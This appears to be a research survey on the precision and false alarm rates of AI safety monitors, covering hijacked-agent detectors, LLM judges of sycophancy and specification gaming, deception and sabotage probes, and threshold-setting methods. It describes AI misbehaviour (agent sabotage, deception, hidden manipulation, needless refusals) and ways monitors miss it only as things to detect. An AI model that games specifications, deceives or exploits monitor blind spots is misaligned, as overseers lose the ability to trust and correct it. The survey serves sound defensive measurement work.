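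Measured precision also depended on which harmless sessions were used. The detector in the second row flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of hard negatives. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision is 11.7% when all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% when all are hard negatives. The 8% in the table is for a mixture in which 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives. A developer could therefore triple this detector's reported precision by testing it on ordinary sessions instead of hard negatives.

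To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid only the tool names in the test sessions. With every name hidden, the false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector that counts tools, and from 4.5% to 74% for the one that uses their order. When they hid about half of the tool calls, the more elaborate detectors no longer outperformed the simpler ones.

The tool-counting detector shows how this can happen. A session with only unknown tools has a count of zero for every known tool, which never occurred in training. When the researchers held out a whole domain, those zeros added 1.65 to 1.90 to the detector's log-odds of an attack, multiplying the odds by five to seven, although the zeros mean only that the tools are new. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely solved the problem for the sequence detector. Its false alarm rate then stayed between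 5% and 7% no matter how many names were hidden in the test.

Some failures have causes other than unknown tools. Another detector used a general text-embedding model, which can represent a new tool's name as easily as a familiar one. Its false alarm rate still rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three held-out domains. In the other two domains, its hit rate fell instead, to 35% and 62%.

The hardest test was a second benchmark, AgentDojo, with recorded runs from five commercial models. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked these sessions better than chance. The tool-counting detector flagged 22% of harmless sessions, close to its original 19%, but the share of hijacked sessions it flagged fell from 77% to 22%. A tester who measured only false alarms would have missed this failure. The full-text detector flagged no sessions. Detectors with the same designs reached an AUROC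 of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable, although the full-text detector seems to have relied on wording specific to each benchmark.

AlignmentCheck transferred, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its false alarm rate varied greatly. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDrift.

AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains have no tools in common. When the researchers held out parts of AgentDojo instead, the tool-counting detector did not consistently perform worse than the one that ignores tools. The collapse on a second benchmark is stronger evidence of a general problem, although it too comes from a single pair of datasets.

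### Language models as monitors

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one harmless response and one case of misbehaviour. The misbehaviour included unsafe answers and code, sycophancy (here, abandoning a right answer because of a misleading hint) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored). Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

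They used one prompt that asked for a simple yes or no, and another that also asked for quotations as evidence. The table shows the results for four models, with d′ calculated from the overall rates:

| Monitor | Yes or no: misses | False alarms | d′ | With evidence: misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 1.2 | 13% | 53% | 1.1 |
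| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 1.4 | 7% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 1.2 |

The prompt that demanded evidence led three of the models to raise more unfounded flags. Because d′ hardly changed, the prompt seems mainly to have lowered their threshold for flagging. Only Qwen3-14B became better at recognising misbehaviour.

The overall rates also average over large differences between tasks. With the yes-or-no prompt, these four models flagged 14% to 25% of the harmless responses in the sycophancy tests but 47% to 65% of those in the specification gaming tests. The models are old, so current monitors may do much better. Some of the flags may also have been reasonable, because the benchmark's "benign" answers to harmful questions came from human preference ratings, and the better of two answers is not necessarily harmless.

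Yang and colleagues also trained monitors on one kind of misbehaviour and tested them on others. The vision experiments had left open whether narrow training causes overcalling, and these results address that question directly. The table gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate for Qwen3-8B:

| Tested on | No extra training | Trained on unsafe code | Trained on sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
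| Unsafe code | 15% / 40% | 0.3% / 3% | 6% / 76% |
| Unsafe answers | 17% / 40% | 34% / 26% | 4% / 63% |
| Sycophantic answers | 60% / 5% | 71% / 9% | 16% / 18% |
| Specification gaming in code | 43% / 47% | 90% / 1% | 15% / 79% |

Narrow training made one monitor flag too much and the other too little. The monitor trained on unsafe code missed 90% of the specification gaming. The one trained on sycophantic answers caught 85% of it, but also flagged 79% of the harmless code. Its d′ on that task was below 0.3 both before and after training, so training made it flag much more code without making it any better at recognising the problem. The experiment does not establish why the two monitors erred in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that their training sets contained different proportions of misbehaviour, since the training data, unlike the test data, did not have to come in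 pairs.

### Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate

AUROC gives weight to thresholds with far more false alarms than any operator would accept. A probe that Gao tested on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for a false alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but their rates on the test cases were 19% and 20%. Each case consisted of ten attempts at a task, and a flag on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm. A probe with a higher AUROC can also perform worse at the chosen threshold. In another of Gao's tests, a change in training lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its hit rate from 78% to 81% and reduced its false alarm rate from 8.7% to 6.7%.

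Probes for deception show a similar gap. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive sessions at a 2% false alarm rate on neutral turns, but only 19% at 1%. Even these figures make the probe look better than it is, because detections are counted per session and false alarms per turn. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn could mean flagging about a third of harmless twenty-turn sessions.

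An average over different kinds of input can also hide a complete failure on one of them. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model but could barely recognise lies that the model told without instructions to lie. These were only 9% of the lies in the test. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on the other 91% and 0.5 (chance) on these would still average 0.94. An average could hide false alarms on a rare kind of harmless input in the same way.

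Comparing hit rates at one fixed false alarm rate avoids some of these problems. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probes for falsehood caught more sabotage by AI agents at a 1% false alarm rate than a monitor based on the large language model Kimi K3. On the agent where the gap was widest, the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began. Their performance was still improving at about 153,000 training examples. These results are for agents at work and do not give a false alarm rate for ordinary conversation.

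In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors with the models' own refusals. They reworded harmful and harmless requests and gave them to 15 models. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused. Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads activations at the end of the user's request, caught 23% of the harmful requests. A linear probe caught 32% and Llama Guard 3 caught 40%. These differences did not appear on familiar data, where all three had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The exact hit rates are less certain than the order of the monitors, because only about 24 flagged harmless requests determined the threshold for each model.

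Latent Guard caught 44% when it read the activations just before the reply instead. At that point the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so the monitor tends to repeat the model's false alarms. For example, when a user asked for synonyms for "happy" that they could "murder" in an essay, Gemma-3-12B refused and Latent Guard flagged the request. Llama-3-8B answered the same request, and Latent Guard did not flag it on that model.

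## How rare harm makes most flags false

The classifier in the running example catches 75% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose it screens a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 75 of the harmful messages and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.74%, so more than 99 in every 100 flags are false.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

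precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The denominator adds the correct flags to the false ones, each as a share of all traffic. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones makes the effect of rarity easier to see:

correct flags ÷ false flags = [p / (1 − p)] × [H / F]

Before any flag, the odds that a message is harmful are p/(1 − p), or 1 to 9,999 here. The classifier is 75 times as likely to flag a harmful message as a harmless one, so H/F is 75. Multiplying the odds by H/F gives about one correct flag for every 133 false ones. For half of the flags to be correct, H/F would have to equal the odds against harm, 9,999.

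H/F covers every message above the threshold, whereas β, which was about 12, applies only to messages exactly at it. A message just above the threshold therefore has about a 1 in 830 chance of being harmful, which is even lower than the chance for the average flagged message.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how high H/F must be for a given share of flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1%, it must be 99 for half of them to be correct and 891 for nine in ten. The paper is about software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence if released. One such tool, COMPAS, gave a "high risk" label to 39.6% of the people whom police later re-arrested for violence and to 9.2% of the others, an H/F of 4.3. In that dataset, 17.3% of people were re-arrested for violence, so 47% of the labels were correct. At a re-arrest rate of 3%, which is more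 typical of the period before trial, only 12% would have been correct.

Pollanen also proves that recalibrating the scores does not change H/F if the scores stay in the same order. Recalibration can make a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of harm, but the same cases still lie above the corresponding threshold.

Raising the threshold increases H/F but makes the classifier miss more harmful messages. In the running example, half of the flags are correct at a threshold of 4.25, but the classifier catches only 11 of the 100 harmful messages. Even this result depends on the normal curve holding far out in the tail.

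### What a small share of unfamiliar traffic adds

Suppose that 5% of the harmless messages are unfamiliar and that the classifier flags 9.2% of them, the false alarm rate when scores are one standard deviation higher. These 50,000 messages produce about 4,600 false alarms, and the other 950,000 produce about 9,500. The total rises from 10,000 to 14,100, and about a third of these false alarms come from the unfamiliar messages. Overall precision falls from 0.74% to 0.53%.

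Precision is much lower within the unfamiliar traffic. If harm is equally rare there and the hit rate is still 75%, only about one flag in 1,200 is correct. A reviewer who gives every flag equal weight will therefore trust these flags far too much.

False alarm rates can differ more between kinds of input than they do in this example. The injection detector ProtectAIv2 flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, according to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). If such tool outputs made up 5% of traffic and harmless emails made up the rest, the tool outputs would cause more than half of the false alarms.

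Pollanen constructs a similar hypothetical case from two groups of defendants who are equally likely to commit violence. Police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members build up more of the recorded "risk factors" that the tool counts. The tool catches 62.4% of the dangerous people in both groups, but its false alarm rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed one. At a base rate of 3%, precision is 64% and 11% respectively. Higher scores among harmless cases can therefore make most flags false in one group even when most flags are correct in another.

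### The argument in computer security

Ignoring the base rate when interpreting evidence is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson argued that false alarms were the real limit on the usefulness of such software, whereas the usual view had been that it needed above all to recognise attacks.

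The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small site with a few dozen computers that produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and its false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision is still 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

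Axelsson groups the records in tens, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day. One security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson worried that someone who finds two real intrusions among 102 alarms would soon stop taking any alarm seriously. No one had run experiments on this in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

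The American military sponsored a large test of intrusion detectors in which new attacks sharply reduced hit rates but did not raise false alarm rates. Axelsson found this odd and suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so the detectors never faced harmless activity that was new to them. Axelsson couldn't get the data to check. Tests of harm classifiers can have the same gap if they include many new jailbreaks but only familiar harmless requests.

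False alarm rates close to what Axelsson wanted are now possible on some data. In *HIDBench* (2026), leading language models averaged 89% precision and a false alarm rate of 0.008% on one intrusion dataset, though they did worse on more complex ones. Precision was high partly because attacks were common in that dataset. At Axelsson's base rate, the same false alarm rate would limit precision to at most 20%.

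Because such small percentages are hard to interpret, security researchers sometimes count false alarms per day instead. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that catches 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. A security team can judge whether it has time to investigate that many.

### Citation checkers and hidden intentions

Conference organisers have begun to use AI to look for made-up references in the papers they receive. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested checkers on 1,119 references, of which 54% were fabricated or contained errors such as the wrong authors. The table shows their hit and false alarm rates, with precision calculated for the benchmark and for a more realistic collection in which 2% of references are bad:

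| Checker | Hit rate | False alarm rate | H/F | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 9.5 | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 5.9 | 87% | 11% |
| Lookup of the paper's identifier | 22% | 4% | 5.1 | 86% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 2.0 | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 1.3 | 61% | 3% |

GPT-5.1 looks usable on the benchmark, where 71% of its flags are correct, but at a base rate of 2%, 24 of every 25 flags are false. The checkers rank in the same order in both columns because the ranking is determined by H/F, which does not depend on the base rate. A low false alarm rate alone does not ensure high precision. The identifier lookup has the lowest false alarm rate in the table, but it catches so little that Claude Opus 4.7 has better precision.

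The 2% is an assumption and may be too high. An audit of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found fabricated references in 53, or about 1.1%. The share of bad references would be even lower, since most references in an affected paper are presumably real. But the audit may have missed some fabricated references, and Kim and colleagues also count real papers cited with wrong details.

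Most of the language models raised more false alarms on newer papers. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent to be in its training data. If 2% of the references were bad, fewer than 3% of its flags would have been correct, even if it had caught every bad one. Two Anthropic models with more recent training data showed almost no rise, perhaps because they had already seen the papers.

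Covert manipulation is harder for a judge to detect because its form may not be known in advance. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, made language models produce answers with ten kinds of "hidden intention", such as promoting a product or claiming false authority. Other models then judged these answers and an equal number of clean ones. When told to look for needless caution and refusals, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the cases with a precision of 82%, which works out to a false alarm rate of about 22%. If only 5% of answers had this fault, precision would be 19%, and at 1% it would be about 4%.

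Judges did worse when the researchers did not tell them which kind of manipulation to look for. Precision at a base rate of 1% follows from their average rates:

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.5% |

The most precise judge missed more than half of the manipulation, and the judge that missed the least flagged two thirds of the clean answers. Some false alarms may have been reasonable, because an answer could contain a different kind of manipulation from the one the researchers had planted. But the researchers made the planted manipulation deliberately obvious, so real cases might be harder to catch.

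Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, will be difficult to enforce. This is convincing if a regulator must prove that a particular answer was manipulative, but less so if the question is whether a model manipulates people at all. Suppose GPT-4.1 judges 10,000 of a model's answers, of which 5% are manipulative. It should flag about 22% of them, compared with 19% if none were manipulative. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even though most of the individual flags are wrong. But a model that never manipulates anyone would produce the same result if GPT-4.1 had a false alarm rate of 22% on its answers.

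Precision is much better when misbehaviour is common. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on runs by AI agents, 8.1% of which had gone wrong. About 60% of the flags from a language model judge were correct, against 9% for a set of fixed rules, hardly better than picking runs at random. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a similar base rate of 8%. At that rate, every flag from GPT-5.4 was correct, though the model missed 31% of the unethical plans. But the 8% comes from the share of malicious requests in chat logs, which is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Even 500 harmless runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. With that false alarm rate, GPT-5.4's precision would be about 1% if only one run in 10,000 were harmful.

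### Estimating how common harm is

An operator who doesn't know the base rate can estimate it by labeling a random sample of traffic. This is simple and doesn't depend on the classifier, but it takes a very large number of labels when harm is rare. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains one harmful message on average, and often contains none. Estimating that rate to within about 20% of its true value takes close to a million labels.

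Weighted sampling needs fewer messages. The operator samples suspicious messages more often than others, then corrects for this by weighting each message by one divided by its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, so an item's chance of selection rises with both its number of views and its risk score. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

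In the running example, suppose the operator uses this method to label one in ten of the 10,000 flagged messages and 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones. The flagged sample should contain seven or eight harmful messages, each standing for ten, which gives a good estimate of the 75 hits. But the unflagged sample has only about a 1 in 40 chance of including any of the 25 misses, and one that is included stands for 990 messages. The estimated total of harmful messages is therefore right on average, but it is usually about 75 and occasionally more than 1,000, when the true total is 100.

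Every message needs some chance of selection, or harm that the classifier scores very low will never be counted. Pinterest adds a small constant to every risk score for this reason. Relying too heavily on the scores can also make the estimate less certain. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the uncertainty range by 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the range nearly three times as wide as moderate use did. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimate became less certain but stayed correct on average.

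The labels can be wrong too, because Pinterest uses a language model to apply them and that model has a false alarm rate. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it reports are false. Missed violations affect the estimate much less, since missing 10% of them lowers it by only 10%.

### When false alarms look like a rise in harm

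An operator can also estimate the base rate from the share of traffic that a classifier flags. This share, m, includes both hits and false alarms:

m = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in an epidemiology journal in 1978:

p = (m − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a classifier flags 1.5% of traffic and has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The estimated base rate of harm is (1.5 − 1)/(75 − 1), or 0.68%. But if unfamiliar inputs have raised the false alarm rate to 1.41%, as in the example above, the correct estimate is 0.12%. Overlooking that increase of 0.41 percentage points makes harm look more than five times as common as it is.

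The error is worse when harm is very rare. Of the original million messages, 0.01% were harmful and the classifier flagged 1.0075%. Applying the correction to that flag rate gives the right estimate. After the unfamiliar messages arrive, the classifier flags 1.417%. An operator who still assumes a false alarm rate of 1% would estimate that 0.56% of messages are harmful, or about 5,600 instead of 100, even though only the harmless traffic had changed.

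Labelling a random hundred of the flagged messages would expose the mistake. If 5,600 messages were harmful, about 30 of the hundred should be harmful, but there will probably be none, or perhaps one.

Even a stable false alarm rate is hard to measure precisely enough for this correction. A calibration set of 10,000 harmless messages measures a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That error alone gives the estimated base rate a standard error of 0.13 points, which is 13 times the true base rate of 0.01%, so the estimate can easily be negative. The correction is useful only when harm is reasonably common or the false alarm rate is extremely low. When one message in 10,000 is harmful, an operator is better off labelling a sample.

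Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring the labeller's error rates on items sampled the same way as the rest, because those rates may differ on examples chosen for convenience. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false alarm rate is at least about a tenth of the measured base rate. When the estimate rises suddenly, the team relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to policy experts before accepting that violations have increased. Most false alarms are borderline content, so an inflated estimate may still reflect something users dislike. Pinterest keeps its actual base rates confidential, so it is impossible to say how often this process has caught a false rise.

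### What a flag triggers

A monitor can be useful even when most of its flags are false. In the running example, the classifier narrows a million messages to about 10,000, which include 75 of the 100 harmful ones. Harm is 74 times as common in this smaller set as in the original traffic. If a flag only sends the message to a more accurate and more expensive model, a precision of 0.74% may be acceptable. But if flagged users lose their accounts, the same precision means punishing 133 innocent people for every guilty one.

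Kim and colleagues make the same distinction for citation checkers. A conference with few reviewers should prefer a low false alarm rate, but a checker that flags too much can be better if missing a fabricated reference is very harmful or a later stage removes the false alarms. They recommend using a flag to prompt human review, because treating it as a finding in effect accuses a named author. Pollanen likewise limits the argument about precision to serious decisions about individuals, such as whether to jail someone before trial.

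*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every flag is expensive and ignoring every flag makes a detector useless, and it proposes rules for waiting before responding. The best response and the best threshold both depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

Even a mild response can be a burden if the same people receive it repeatedly. False alarms add up over a user's messages, as they do over the steps of an agent's session. A user who sends ten ordinary harmless messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is 62% for someone whose work produces unfamiliar messages, such as a biologist whose messages are screened by a classifier trained mostly on other subjects. Sending flagged messages to a weaker model might inconvenience most users occasionally, but it would make the service unreliable for that biologist.

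## Choosing the threshold

An operator can flag a message or let it through, and either choice can be a mistake. Let C_F be the cost of flagging a harmless message and C_M the cost of missing a harmful one, with correct decisions costing nothing. If a message has probability q of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − q)C_F on average and letting it through costs qC_M. Flagging is cheaper when

q / (1 − q) > C_F / C_M

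By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds before anyone looked at the score, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio at that score. Dividing both sides by p/(1 − p) gives the rule:

flag when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_F / C_M]

The right-hand side is the best value of β. In the running example, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(3x − 4.5), so the best threshold is 1.5 + (ln β)/3. The table shows where it lies when one message in 10,000 is harmful:

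| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | Threshold | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 4.57 | 0.0002% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 7% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 23% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 51% | 99.9% |

An operator who considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad would flag almost nothing. The best threshold falls by 0.77 each time a miss becomes ten times as bad relative to a false alarm. The threshold of 2.33 used so far is best if a miss is about 830 times as bad as a false alarm.

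If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the operator should flag any message with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The average message has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so without a classifier the operator would do better to block all million messages than to let them all through. Blocking them causes about a million false alarms, while letting through the 100 harmful ones is as bad as ten million. With the classifier and a threshold of 0.73, the misses and false alarms together are as bad as about 349,000 false alarms.

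### Putting numbers on the costs

Correct decisions can also do some harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general rule that accounts for this, using only the difference between the outcomes of flagging and not flagging the same message. If flagged messages go to a weaker model, the loss from a false alarm is the difference between a good answer and a slightly worse one. The loss from a miss is the extra harm from letting the message through, which may be small if a flagged attacker can simply reword the request and try again.

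*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the rule as a probability threshold of C_F/(C_F + C_M), which is about 0.1% when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. (Nesse's smoke detector follows the same rule with a ratio of 100.) But *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that this version needs calibrated probabilities, and a harm classifier's scores often only rank its inputs. An operator with uncalibrated scores can try every threshold on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest weighted sum of misses and false alarms.

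Google DeepMind did something close to this with its probes for requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, not individual errors, so they already include the base rate, and their ratio of 10 is β. This matches the second row of the table above, so if one Gemini prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a miss would count as much as 1,000 false alarms.

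The paper also gives results for an earlier choice of weights, in which misses counted for a fifth as much:

| Error | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26% | 39% |

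The team raised the weight on misses because the original one led to extremely high miss rates. In other words, it looked at the error rates and adjusted the costs until the rates seemed acceptable. This is a sensible way to work when nobody knows the true costs, but it means that the weights are not independent evidence that the threshold is right. (The weights also affected which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the two columns may differ in more than the threshold.)

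### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

Developers of harm classifiers often avoid deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss by choosing a false alarm rate and accepting the resulting hit rate. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Anthropic's researchers set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models.

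The Neyman–Pearson approach needs only ordinary traffic, which is plentiful. It does not require an estimate of the base rate, and its threshold stays the same when the base rate changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping groups of scores and a 5% limit on false alarms. When positives become twice as common as negatives, the threshold that minimises total errors drops, raising the false alarm rate to 25.7%, while the Neyman–Pearson threshold keeps it at 5%.

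Choosing a false alarm rate still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the running example, a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, which catches 46% of harmful messages. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, this threshold is best for someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms, and if one in a million is harmful, that number rises to 8,500. An operator who doesn't know the base rate therefore doesn't know which judgement the threshold implies. This matters less for a more sensitive classifier, because it misses fewer harmful messages at the same false alarm rate. With a d′ of 5 instead of 3, it would catch 97% of them.

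The actual false alarm rate may be higher than the operator intended. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless examples in the dataset scored above it. The actual rate was above 5% about half the time, because the highest scores in a sample are sometimes low by chance, and the threshold is then set too low.

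Their solution is to leave some room for bad luck. The operator sorts the scores of n harmless examples that played no part in training, and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold. Consider the score that exactly a share α of all harmless inputs exceed. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n examples fall below that score, and each does so with probability 1 − α. So

P(true false alarm rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

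where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The operator picks the smallest k that keeps this probability below a chosen level, such as 5%. With a 1% limit on false alarms and 1,000 harmless examples, only four of them may score above the threshold, when one might have expected ten. With 10,000 examples, 83 may. In the running example, the hit rate would typically be about 66% with the smaller sample and 73% with the larger one, compared with 75% for a threshold at exactly 1%.

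The method also needs a minimum number of examples, as *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) notes. The minimum is the same as for a clean test, which is 299 for a 1% limit. With exactly that many examples, the threshold is the highest score among them.

A guarantee of this kind makes the false alarm rate more predictable but doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested conformal prediction, a family of methods with similar guarantees, on checking whether face photographs meet the standard for travel documents. When every photograph had to be classified, a calibrated classifier with an adjustable threshold did at least as well as conformal prediction.

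### A guarantee for replies in progress

Monitors that check a reply repeatedly as a model writes it have many chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) limits the false alarm rate for the whole reply or conversation instead of for each check. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate drops below a fixed threshold, and an alarm at any point in a safe output counts as a false alarm.

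They offer two guarantees. The weaker one keeps the false alarm rate within a limit ε on average over possible calibration sets. If a of the n safe calibration outputs set off the monitor, the threshold must satisfy

(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 safe outputs for calibration and a false alarm limit of 1%, at most nine of those outputs may trigger the classifier. A stronger guarantee keeps the false alarm rate within the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets, such as 5%, but it requires a stricter threshold and usually more data.

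Schirmer and colleagues tested both on solutions to maths problems and on two collections of harmful exchanges, and the false alarm rate stayed within its limit as promised. A more complicated alternative, which trains a separate model for each step, exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on solutions written by a weak model. On the maths problems, the simple monitors raised correct alarms about halfway through a solution. The alternatives caught more wrong solutions, but much later.

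The hit rate depended heavily on the verifier. One trained to spot harm in unfinished replies caught nearly all the harmful replies in its dataset, while the general-purpose Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in Anthropic's collection of conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers. On the maths problems, replacing the verifier with the writing model's own confidence in each word cut the hit rate from over 90% to about 50%, at a false alarm rate of about 30%.

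Those rates are far above the 0.1% that Anthropic aimed for, and the lowest limit in the comparison of verifiers was 5%. The guarantee holds at any limit, but the experiments show little about how many harmful replies the method would catch at a false alarm rate that a public service could tolerate. Operators can also use the method to limit the rate of missed harmful replies, but setting that limit low makes false alarms frequent.

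The guarantee's main assumption is that the labelled calibration outputs and future outputs are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of sources. It therefore doesn't apply when a monitor calibrated on ordinary chat is used on a laboratory's technical questions.

### Why ordinary chat is a poor guide for specialists

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of Anthropic's system that refused 0.38% of production traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. A chemist asking advanced questions could therefore be flagged far more often than the overall figure suggests. Similarly, the Gemini probe flagged ten times as many harmless security requests as ordinary prompts at the same threshold.

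*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports an even larger gap for probes that check requests before an AI agent uses a retrieval tool. The researchers wrote harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, with aims such as education or fact-checking. Probes trained without such examples flagged 91% to 100% of these harmless requests at their original thresholds.

Adding specialists' messages to the calibration set in proportion to their traffic helps only a little. In the earlier mixture, 5% of harmless messages are unfamiliar and score one standard deviation higher. To bring the overall false alarm rate back down to 1%, the threshold must rise from 2.33 to 2.47, where it flags 0.7% of familiar messages and 7% of unfamiliar ones. A biologist therefore still faces ten times the false alarm rate of other users.

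### When only the base rate changes

When harm becomes more common but harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before, the operator can keep the classifier and recalculate β. If the base rate in the running example rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls from 10 to 1 and the best threshold falls from 2.27 to 1.50.

For a classifier that outputs calibrated probabilities, Elkan proves an equivalent correction. In terms of odds, it is

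new odds of harm = old odds × [new base odds / old base odds]

Many classifiers learn from data in which about half the examples are harmful, so the base odds of harm are about 1 to 1. If such a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of harm, the odds are 9 to 1. In traffic where one message in 10,000 is harmful, the base odds are 1 to 9,999, so the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

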